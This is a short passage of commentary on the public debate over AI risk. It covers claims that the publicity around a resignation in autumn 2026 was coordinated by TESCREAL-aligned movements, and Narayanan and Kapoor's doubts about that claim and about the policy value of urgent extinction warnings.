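Suspicion was already high in the autumn of 2026. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, wrote that the publicity around Coxon's resignation appeared to be a "coordinated effort" by people in the movements that Torres and Gebru call TESCREAL. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same unanimous response and understand why people thought it was organised, but they doubt that it was. They also doubt that urgent public warnings necessarily lead to better policy. For example, warning people that everyone may die may not make them more likely to ask legislators for better backups at local power companies.
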